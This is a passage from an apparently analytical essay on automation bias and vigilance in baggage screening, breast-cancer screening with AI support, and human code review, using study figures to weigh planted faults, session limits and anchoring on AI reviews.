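The field study may make long sessions look safer than they are, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. They might do worse in a fixed hour at a noisy checkpoint. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) counts only four real-world studies of declining detection over time, including two with radar operators and one in breast screening, but it omits Meuter and Lacherez.

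For code review, these results are a reason to monitor how fast people review as well as how long. A one-hour limit on review sessions would not stop a programmer from approving 30 changes in that hour. Limiting the amount of code reviewed per hour would address this more directly, but the airport figures can't be used to set that limit, because screening a bag takes seconds and reviewing a pull request can take an afternoon.

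### Planting faults in pull requests

Suppose that two in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and a team wants its reviewers to find that about one change in ten does. It adds *n* dummy changes to the queue, each with a planted fault:

(2 + *n*) / (100 + *n*) = 0.10

This gives an *n* of about 8.9, so the team needs nine planted faults, and its reviewers have 9% more changes to read. If the team instead hid the faults in real, sound changes, eight would be enough, but reviewers would have to reread those eight after the faults were removed.

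Even then, 10% may be too low. People were already missing many targets at that level, which was the starting point in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. Dispersed planting in their first experiment raised the overall share to 25%. Reaching that share in code review would take about 31 planted faults for every 100 real changes. Airports plant far fewer, but partly to score and motivate screeners.

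Nine planted faults are also too few to estimate an individual reviewer's hit rate precisely. A reviewer who finds six of them has a measured hit rate of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 88%. The table shows how slowly the estimate improves at nine planted faults per 100 changes. The last column scales down the airport result of 0.7 at 100 images, using the standard formula for tests of different lengths.

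| Real changes reviewed | Planted faults | Found | Range for the true hit rate | Reliability of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 6 | 35–88% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 45 | 30 | 52–79% | 0.51 |
| 1,100 | 99 | 66 | 57–75% | 0.70 |

The reliability figures assume that programmers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, which may not be true. Still, a ranking of reviewers based on nine faults each would mostly reflect luck. Pooling the results of 11 reviewers would give a usable estimate for the team after only 100 changes each.

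Extra suspicion also leads to more false alarms. Suppose planting faults raises the hit rate on real faults from 60% to 75% and triples the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, roughly the increase that Chen and Howe saw with the discs. If two of every 100 real changes are faulty, reviewers would catch 0.3 more faults per 100 changes and wrongly flag about ten more sound changes, or about 33 extra false alarms for each extra fault caught. This would be too many for misaligned buttons but acceptable for holes in a payment system, particularly since a false alarm in code review may require only a short explanation from the author.

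The choice of planted faults also matters. If the letter experiments are a guide, reviewers who are given only planted database-injection flaws will look for database queries and be no better at noticing a missing permission check. The planted faults may not have to match the real ones exactly, though. In one of Wolfe's experiments, people found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently, while a common water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. A sensible start would be to plant several variants of faults modelled on the team's own past incidents.

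Planting may do little to help reviewers catch faults that they look at but fail to recognise. In the eye-tracking experiment, it reduced misses where people never looked at the target, but did not reliably reduce misses where they looked straight at it. A reviewer who reads `return expires_at < now()` and sees nothing wrong has made the second kind of miss. But the target in the experiment was a T, which everyone already knows how to recognise, whereas feedback on a planted time-zone bug could teach the reviewer something new.

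Removing planted faults is harder in software than at an airport, where the fake bomb exists only on the screen. A planted fault in a pull request is real code, and if the reviewer approves it, an automated system may merge it within seconds. Dummy changes that the system can never merge are the safest option, though reviewers may recognise them if they serve no plausible purpose. The review tool could instead display altered lines without changing the stored code, but a careful reviewer who downloaded and ran the code would then test a version without the fault.

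Teams can ask for consent without ruining the exercise. Chen and Howe told their participants about the catch trials because they could not have deceived professional radiologists in a clinic, and the hit rate still rose. Reviewers would need to know that faults are planted and what the scores are for, but not which changes contain the faults. Developers who wrote the real changes should have a say too, since a colleague might otherwise blame them for a fault that someone else inserted.

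It is unclear whether any software team has planted faults in its everyday reviews and published the hit rates. Companies that try this may keep the results private, as airports do, because an attacker could use them to estimate the chance of getting a malicious change past a reviewer.

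## Breast screening: wrong AI suggestions, long sessions and second readers

Breast screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A reader, usually a radiologist, then clears each woman or recalls her for further tests. About one woman in a hundred has cancer, so the reader, like a code reviewer, works through a long queue of mostly sound cases, often with an AI system's opinion on the screen.

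### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

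| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated mammograms without an AI suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions they would have got right alone. The AI's error rate was also unrealistic, since a hospital would be very unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

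*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British National Health Service (NHS) read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% (about ten) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. Eye tracking showed that they also moved their gaze around these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, but that drop looks too small to explain all the extra misses.

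In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something on a normal mammogram, yet the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, which six of the ten readers wrongly marked when working alone but only two did with the AI. The AI had given its three marks scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. Taib and colleagues advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers without adding marks, because cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read instead of 25.

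The harm in practice depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose it misses a share *m* of cancers, and each of those becomes 32 percentage points less likely to be found. To break even, the AI must raise the hit rate on the other cancers by

*g* = 0.32 × *m* / (1 − *m*)

An AI that misses one cancer in ten needs a gain of only 3.6 points on the cancers it catches, while one that misses a third needs 16 points. The formula assumes that readers rely equally on good and bad tools, which is doubtful. Radiologists did detect cancer more accurately with AI support in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This narrower search helps detection if the AI has marked the right place but harms it otherwise.

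Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) showed nine radiologists brain scans in which an AI had wrongly marked healthy arteries as bulging. Inexperienced readers confidently dismissed 19 of 30 such findings without the AI but only seven with it, while very experienced readers dismissed 19 either way.

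In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast cases. Early trainees chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, at 89.3% when the estimate was wrong and 90.7% when it was right.

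In both experiments, readers were given the relevant evidence, either as a mark to inspect or as a written finding. The NHS readers had to find cancers without such a prompt, and their hit rate fell despite a median of 14 years' experience. A senior programmer might likewise find it easy to reject a bad comment from an AI reviewer but still overlook a fault the AI didn't mention.

### Explanations and warnings

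In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing how probable each AI output is, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tested related remedies with 92 radiologists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023). Each radiologist rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, and eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong.

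Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, or a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. In a second study, participants had all of these aids, and some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its failings or both. Overall, participants were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference.

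This was a pilot study with about 13 people in each of seven groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also ignored some of the help, opening the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. But the results show why a general warning is a poor remedy. When participants disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time, because the suggestions were more accurate than they were. They needed a way to tell which suggestions to doubt, since distrusting all of them would have led to more errors.

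The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends forming an opinion before opening the AI's output and recording every disagreement with it. After a year, the record would show where the tool fails in that department. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research that gives some support for reading first, in which a poor detection tool significantly worsened radiologists' performance when its marks were visible from the start. In code review, a tool could hide the AI reviewer's comments until the human reviewer has entered a provisional verdict.

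### Reading 200 cases without a break

In Mackworth's early vigilance experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of these jumps after half an hour.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues looked for the same vigilance decrement in everyday screening. They used records on 1,069,566 women from 46 English screening centres, where 360 readers had examined the mammograms. The software recorded the time of every decision, so they could count how many cases a reader had examined since last pausing for at least 20 minutes.

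The hit rate did not fall significantly over 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours. Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last rates would amount to 28,400 recalls. The average reading time also fell, from 73.7 seconds per case at the start to 55.1 seconds at the 200th.

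Readers' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue apparently stayed about the same, while their decision threshold rose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start with such a low threshold that raising it mostly spares women with minimal signs of cancer. In a programme where readers start with a higher threshold, the same rise could make them miss more cancers.

The result does not rule out a modest decline in the odds of finding a cancer. The odds changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to odds about 8% lower, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher.

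### Was it the session or the cases?

Recalls might have fallen because the women whose mammograms came later in the queue looked healthier. The researchers could check this because the records came from a randomised trial of case order. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial's protocol, explains that readers in England usually review mammograms from 30 to 50 women in a batch. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, they will be tired when they reach the same women. In half of the trial, the second reader therefore went through the batch in reverse order.

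Reversing the order did not improve cancer detection, but it helped the researchers study fatigue. The two readers saw the same women in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer as the batch went on, so differences between the women cannot explain the fall. This check covers only about the first 60 cases, because the trial reversed single batches, not whole sessions. People who chose long sessions might simply have been faster and less inclined to recall, so the researchers also compared sessions of similar minimum length. Recalls and reading times fell in those too.

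Readers chose when to stop, so tired ones may have stopped before their 200th case. They could also look at a difficult mammogram for as long as they liked, whereas the hand on Mackworth's clock kept moving even if no one had noticed the jump. Code reviewers can usually choose when to stop and how long to look, unless a manager sets a quota or an agent is waiting for an answer.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues oppose limiting viewing time in breast screening, as is done for baggage screeners. They recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length readers choose, partly because false alarms increase again after a break. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. But the researchers warn against assuming that the result holds for other kinds of work.

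### The Norwegian decline

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, studied 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists and found that they detected a slightly smaller share of cancers later in a batch. The estimated share was 88.6% at the tenth case, 87.7% at the 60th and 85.9% at the 150th. For every 1,000 cancers, a radiologist would miss 27 more at the 150th position than at the tenth, though the second radiologist might catch some of them. Radiologists also flagged a smaller share of healthy women later in a batch.

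These hit rates are too high in absolute terms, because the study left out cancers that both radiologists missed. The order of cases may also have affected the result. Cancers were nearly twice as common among the first three cases in a batch as after the 66th, apparently because radiologists sometimes moved suspicious cases forward after a tip from a colleague. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of their main analysis, but radiologists could have moved other suspicious cases forward too.

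The English and Norwegian studies differ less in their estimates than in their conclusions. Norwegian radiologists found 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the tenth case and 3.7 at the 150th, a fall of about 8%. The English estimate implies a fall of 5% to 6% over the same range, which could be due to chance. Any decline is small compared with the 32-point drop when the AI missed a cancer.

The right batch size probably depends on the material. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that the Norwegian team suggested batches of 60 to 70 mammograms, while readers of breast MRI scans, which are more complex, tended to become less accurate after 50. Neither number applies directly to pull requests, because half of the English mammograms took 36 seconds or less to read.

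### Two readers who work separately

European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram. In independent double reading, each reader decides without knowing the other's verdict. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group settles the case. In Norway, a case goes to a joint discussion if either radiologist finds it at all suspicious.

If each reader misses 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. The benefit in practice is smaller, probably because both readers tend to miss the same faint cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, roughly a tenth of what a typical programme finds. Many programmes also make the two readings less independent.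 Most of the English centres, for example, let the second reader see the first reader's decision.

An AI can replace the first reader, but the second reader may then add less. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI alone found 83.6% of cancers and radiologists found an average of 84.3%. A second radiologist, who made the final decision, raised the rate by 6.4 percentage points, to 90.7%, when a radiologist had read first, but by only 1.6 points, to 85.2%, when the AI had. The cases contained far more cancers than normal screening, so these figures may not hold in a clinic. Still, they suggest that a software team should not treat an AI reviewer followed by a human as equivalent to two human reviewers.

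### One reader or two, according to risk

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the two groups.

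*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

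| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported procedure therefore met the limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

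The rise in the hit rate probably overstates the benefit. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the trial's two-year follow-up, and others might never have made the woman ill (overdiagnosis). Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Similarly, an AI code reviewer can raise a team's count of faults found by flagging many that would never have affected a user.

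The division of labour worked because the AI placed most of the cancers in a small high-risk group. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% who scored 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found six among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7. On its own, that count could be misleading, since a low score might lead the only reader to overlook a cancer. The interval cancers are better evidence that this did not happen often. A risk score for code would need to separate risky changes from safe ones about as well to justify a similar cut in review.

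Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores. They expected high scores to make radiologists more suspicious and low scores to make them less so, which would reduce both misses and false alarms. The procedure also had several protections:

- At least one radiologist read every mammogram.
- Radiologists first looked at the image without the AI's marks, though they could see its score.
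- The AI marked suspicious areas only on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10.
- Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The trial tested all of this as a package, so it cannot show which parts mattered. It involved one reading centre, 16 mostly experienced radiologists and one AI product. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe. The trial's results are compatible with the finding that readers miss more cancers when the AI misses them. The trial measured the overall result of AI support in ordinary screening, where cancers that the AI misses are rare. Such cancers made up nearly a quarter of the test used by Taib and colleagues.

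### How screening finds its misses

Breast screening programmes can estimate their hit rate without planting test cases, because a missed cancer usually grows until the woman or her doctor notices it. In England, the cancer registry reports these later diagnoses to the screening centres. Screening found 8,761 cancers among the million women in the English study, and doctors diagnosed 2,046 more within three years.

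Radiologists can then return to the earlier mammogram. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a Norwegian review in which three experienced radiologists sorted interval cancers by whether the earlier mammogram showed no visible signs, minimal signs or obvious signs that the reader should have caught. Cox and Powell (2014) audited one English service in *PB.12. Audit and root-cause analysis of classification 2 and 3 interval cancers* and counted 220 interval cancers among 93,296 women. The earlier mammogram had looked uncertain or suspicious in 52 of these cases. The other 168 should not count against the readers in the same way. This sorting is still somewhat harsh on readers, because a reviewer who knows where the cancer appeared will see signs that were easy to overlook before.

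Software has no equivalent of the cancer registry. A fault may never cause a visible failure, or a later rewrite may remove it before anyone notices. When something does break, programmers often repair it without recording which change introduced the fault, though they could usually find out from the codebase's history of who wrote and approved each line. A team that traced every serious failure this way would still miss the faults nobody noticed, but for each failure it could check whether the fault was visible in the change, what the AI reviewer had reported and how many other changes the human reviewer had handled that day.

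## Experiments with programmers reviewing code

Programmers, like baggage screeners and radiologists, have long been advised to limit how much they review at once. The usual advice is no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under about 500 lines an hour, for at most 60 to 90 minutes. These numbers come from a study that ended in May 2006 and covered one team at Cisco, the network equipment maker.

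### The Cisco limits

Smart Bear, which sells code review software, ran the study and published the results. According to its summary on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers, 50 developers used the company's own tool for ten months to review every change to a teleconferencing product. They reviewed 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews. The average of 1,280 lines per review was more than three times the maximum that Smart Bear later recommended. The full account is in a book by Jason Cohen, the company's founder according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

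Smart Bear judged reviews by defect density, the number of defects reviewers recorded per 1,000 lines. Density dropped steeply once a change exceeded 200 lines. It was also below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, according to a passage quoted by Conley (2009) in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*.

Like a tally of review comments, defect density does not show how many defects there were to find. A change that renames one function throughout a program may run to 1,000 lines and contain almost no defects. Reviewers will read it quickly because it is easy, and its density will be low however well they do. The connection between density and speed is partly arithmetic:

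defects per 1,000 lines = defects per hour ÷ thousands of lines per hour

Conley points out that the Cisco reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour will find 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, but 25 when reading 600. The lower figure could mean that the reviewer missed more defects by reading faster or that the code was simpler and had fewer to find, and the Cisco data cannot show which.

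Small changes also distort the densities, because a single defect gives a ten-line change a density of 100 and a 400-line change a density of 2.5. The highest densities will therefore appear among small changes even if reviewers are equally good at every size. In 61% of the 300 reviews that Smart Bear sampled and read closely to count defects, reviewers had found none, so the density was zero.

The one-hour limit rests partly on a mistake in reasoning. Smart Bear argued that if people should review at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour, they should stop after an hour. But someone who reads 400 lines at 200 an hour needs two hours. The company also reported that detection fell off after about an hour, which is better evidence, though again it didn't know how many defects were left to find.

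Smart Bear interpreted low defect density differently when authors had annotated their changes for the reviewer beforehand, as they had in about 15% of reviews. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes, and Smart Bear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. The notes could also have made reviewers less careful, so the company checked 300 annotated reviews and found many in which reviewers argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. Conley was not convinced and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines. The question matters more now that a coding agent can attach a fluent explanation to every change, whether or not it has caught its own mistakes.

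The company, which now spells its name SmartBear, still recommends the limits. Its *Best Practices for Code Review*, which also offers a free trial of its software, says a review within those limits should find 70% to 90% of defects. That figure could not have come from the Cisco study, which had no count of the defects present. In later experiments with planted faults, reviewers mostly found about half or fewer.

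Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 public projects, each of which changed at least two files, and checked whether those files later needed a bug fix. Files from changes of about ten files were the least likely to need one, and the rate was higher for both very small and very large changes. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds of any given file receiving a review comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower those odds by about 60%.

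More than half of the files in the data later appeared in a bug fix, so the measure probably reflects how often a file is changed as well as what its reviewers missed. The study also counts files instead of lines. It therefore does not refute the 400-line limit, but it gives no reason to think that smaller changes are always safer or that 400 lines is a threshold. This matters to teams that automatically block oversized changes.

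### Splitting mixed changes

Programmers often combine unrelated work in one change, such as a new feature and a tidy-up of old code. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) tested whether separating such work helps. They asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 changed lines in a simple arcade game. Half received the changes in one pull request and half in two, one for a new enemy's behaviour and one for the tidy-up. The researchers had planted three faults.

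The 14 reviewers of the mixed change found 20 of a possible 42 faults, and the 14 reviewers of the split change found 17. This difference could easily be chance. Only one person in the experiment found the third fault. Average review time was also about the same, at 14 minutes for the mixed change and 13 for the split one.

Splitting the change did reduce false alarms, from six to one. One reviewer of the mixed change complained that a variable was never used, when it controlled how many times a loop ran. With numbers this small, the size of the reduction is very uncertain, but it makes sense that people misjudge correct code more often when they have to work out which lines belong together.

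Both groups read the same 100 lines, so the experiment tested the effect of mixing changes together but not the effect of volume. It was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on the hit rate in either direction. A team that splits an agent's 2,000-line change into ten parts may get fewer mistaken objections, but it still has to review all 2,000 lines.

### What comes first gets more attention

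Most review tools list files alphabetically. Bacchelli reports in *Code review effectiveness* that reviewers start with the top file in more than half of reviews.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers find. They gave 106 participants a code change of five short files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for some participants. One fault was in a discount rule that, according to its comment, gave 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The odds of finding this fault were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find it when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

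The other fault was a missing instruction in a list of shipping rates, which made the program charge British customers twice. Its position made no difference. Perhaps reviewers can spot the missing instruction from the lines around it, but can find the discount fault only by comparing the code with the comment. Participants also spent less time looking at the last file than at the first.

In real projects, the effect of file order looks small. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. Even that gap may not come from reviewers' attention, because the files are listed alphabetically, which is not a random order. Test files, for example, tend to come late.

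Some programmers choose to read the tests before the code being tested. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) compared this with the opposite order in an online experiment with 92 developers. They planted bugs, which make a program work incorrectly, and maintainability problems, such as a misleading name. In the table, "production code" means the code that users run.

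| Share found | Tests first | Production code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% |
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability problems in production code | 8% | 21% |
| Maintainability problems in tests | 18% | 13% |

Only the differences in the second and third rows were statistically significant. Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the test code, but found fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Reviews took about seven minutes in either order.

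Changing the order of files seems mainly to shift reviewers' attention from some files to others, since one always has to come last. This can still help if the team knows which files need the most attention. Bacchelli suggests that authors point reviewers to the hardest part of a change. When one agent has written both the code and its tests, there is a good case for reading the tests first, because the same misunderstanding may appear in both. In the earlier example of logins that expire hours late, a reviewer who had read the tests first might have asked what would happen in New York.

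### Reminders and checklists

Reviewers can usually see one another's comments, which might show them what to look for or make them overlook everything else. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested both possibilities with 85 developers. Each developer reviewed one of two code changes. Both changes contained three bugs, two of them of the same type. Some developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of those two.

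In the first change, the comment concerned a function that would crash if another part of the program passed it an empty value. Reviewers rarely check for this, because they assume whoever wrote the calling code has done so. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of this type, compared with two of the 17 who did not.

In the second change, the comment concerned a corner case, an unusual input that the code handled wrongly. Programmers already look for these, and the comment made no clear difference. Ten of the 22 people who saw the comment found the second corner case, as did eight of the 25 who didn't see it.

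The comments did not clearly distract people from the remaining bug either, though the evidence on this is weaker. In the first change, 14 of the 21 people who saw the comment found the unrelated bug (67%), compared with 14 of the 17 who did not see it (82%). The difference could be chance, or it could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Some of those who missed this bug said they had assumed the tests covered such cases. This is the kind of omission error the pilots made, except that the reviewers relied on tests rather than an automated aid.

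A checklist is a set of reminders, so these results suggest that it should list things reviewers tend to forget. An item such as "check the logic" would probably add little. SmartBear calls checklists the most effective way to eliminate frequent mistakes but gives no data. In their paper on tests, Spadini and colleagues summarise research on a more detailed alternative, in which each reader follows a scenario with specific instructions. Porter and Votta found that this helped people inspect software requirements, and several replications had similar results, but two other teams reported contradictory ones. None of this establishes how much a checklist helps someone review a pull request.

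### Starting from an AI's review

An AI review contains many comments, and reviewers may assume it lists every problem instead of using it as a reminder. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, from duplicated code to serious bugs. In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automated.

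| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Problems of all kinds reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for other problems that people found on their own, and 1.6 for other problems from GPT-4. In one program, GPT-4's review missed a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16. In another case, it recommended adding comments to code that was already clear.

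The automated reviews also narrowed where people looked for problems. People who worked alone commented on a wide variety of lines, while those with an automated review mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned. This is anchoring, in which a starting point limits later judgment. Similarly, the radiologists with AI support looked less at unmarked parts of the breast.

A rough calculation shows how much anchoring might have cost. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the AI finds a share *a* of the problems, and the person keeps those and finds a share *k* of the rest, then

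share found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

With *a* at 0.42 and a total of 0.50, the reviewers added very little. They found only about 14% of the problems GPT-4 had missed (*k* ≈ 0.14), whereas people working alone found about half of all the problems. If the reviewers had also found half of what remained, the total would have been 71%. This calculation mixes an average with a median, and GPT-4 probably found the easier problems and left the harder ones, so anchoring cannot explain the whole shortfall.

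Reviewers took somewhat longer when they were given automated reviews, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even those who received a complete and correct list had to check each item against the code. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews hardly changed. Tufano and colleagues warn that with 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect real differences.

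The study's main weakness today is the age of its AI model. By the formula, a better AI reviewer would help even if people remained just as anchored. If the AI found 80% of the problems (*a* = 0.8) and developers found 14% of the rest (*k* = 0.14), the total would be 83%. That is far more than the developers found alone, but less than the 90% they would reach if they still found half of the rest. The finding that AI review does not increase the number of serious problems found may therefore be out of date, though people may still search less after reading an AI review.

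Newer models are much better at finding some kinds of fault. In experiments described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, such as a leap-year rule that went wrong at the turn of a century. When spotting the bug required knowing the conventions of the field, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function estimated an interest rate by the wrong method of interpolation. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were in the right order, then judged the function correct. A person who followed that comment would check the order of the data and might never ask about the method. These tests used only five short functions each and no human reviewers, but they suggest that anchoring would now do most harm with bugs of this kind.

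Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code themselves before they open the AI's review. They did not test this remedy, which radiologists have also proposed. It would save no time, but the AI's review could then add to what people find without directing where they look.

### Code labelled as AI-generated

A label that identifies AI-written code might make reviewers more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool and showing the prompt that had supposedly produced them. But people had written all the code, which the researchers took from versions that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Each passage had a label for some participants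 and none for others, so any difference came from the label, not the code.

Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. For a six-line passage with nested conditions, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15 seconds, or 33%. For a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made no meaningful difference for very short code.

The label did not change how far the eyes jumped between one point and the next. The researchers used the length of these jumps to measure thoroughness, because shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. Many participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. They had read it for longer, but not more thoroughly by this measure.

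The experiment cannot show whether the label helps people find faults, because the researchers deliberately did not score who found the faults they had planted in all four files. They told participants this. Some evidence suggests that the extra time could help. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs, and the students who caught the life-support aid's wrong diagnosis had also slowed down. But neither result shows that a label would produce the same benefit, and reviewers may spend the extra 15 seconds confused rather than checking the code more carefully.

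The interviews suggest that the label also changed what some people looked for, with 12 of the 32 applying different standards to labelled code. Those who trusted AI tended to expect sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. If that carries over to everyday work, a label could make trusting reviewers less likely to notice a wrong calculation, even though they spend longer on the code.

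Fourteen participants used the prompt. Some compared the code with it line by line to see whether the tool had done what the author asked, and others read the prompt first as an explanation. So part of the label's effect comes from having the prompt, and a bare "AI-generated" tag might have less effect. The effect might also fade at a company where AI writes most of the code, because reviewers would see the tag on nearly every change and get used to it.

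Neither the eye-tracking study nor the GPT-4 experiment measured how many faults people find in AI-written code. Khojah and colleagues used human-written code and did not measure how many faults reviewers found. Tufano and colleagues did, but took most of their programs from public code collections. A direct test would give reviewers AI-written and human-written versions of the same change with the same faults, label half of each, and count the faults found and the false alarms.

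## Approval prompts from coding agents

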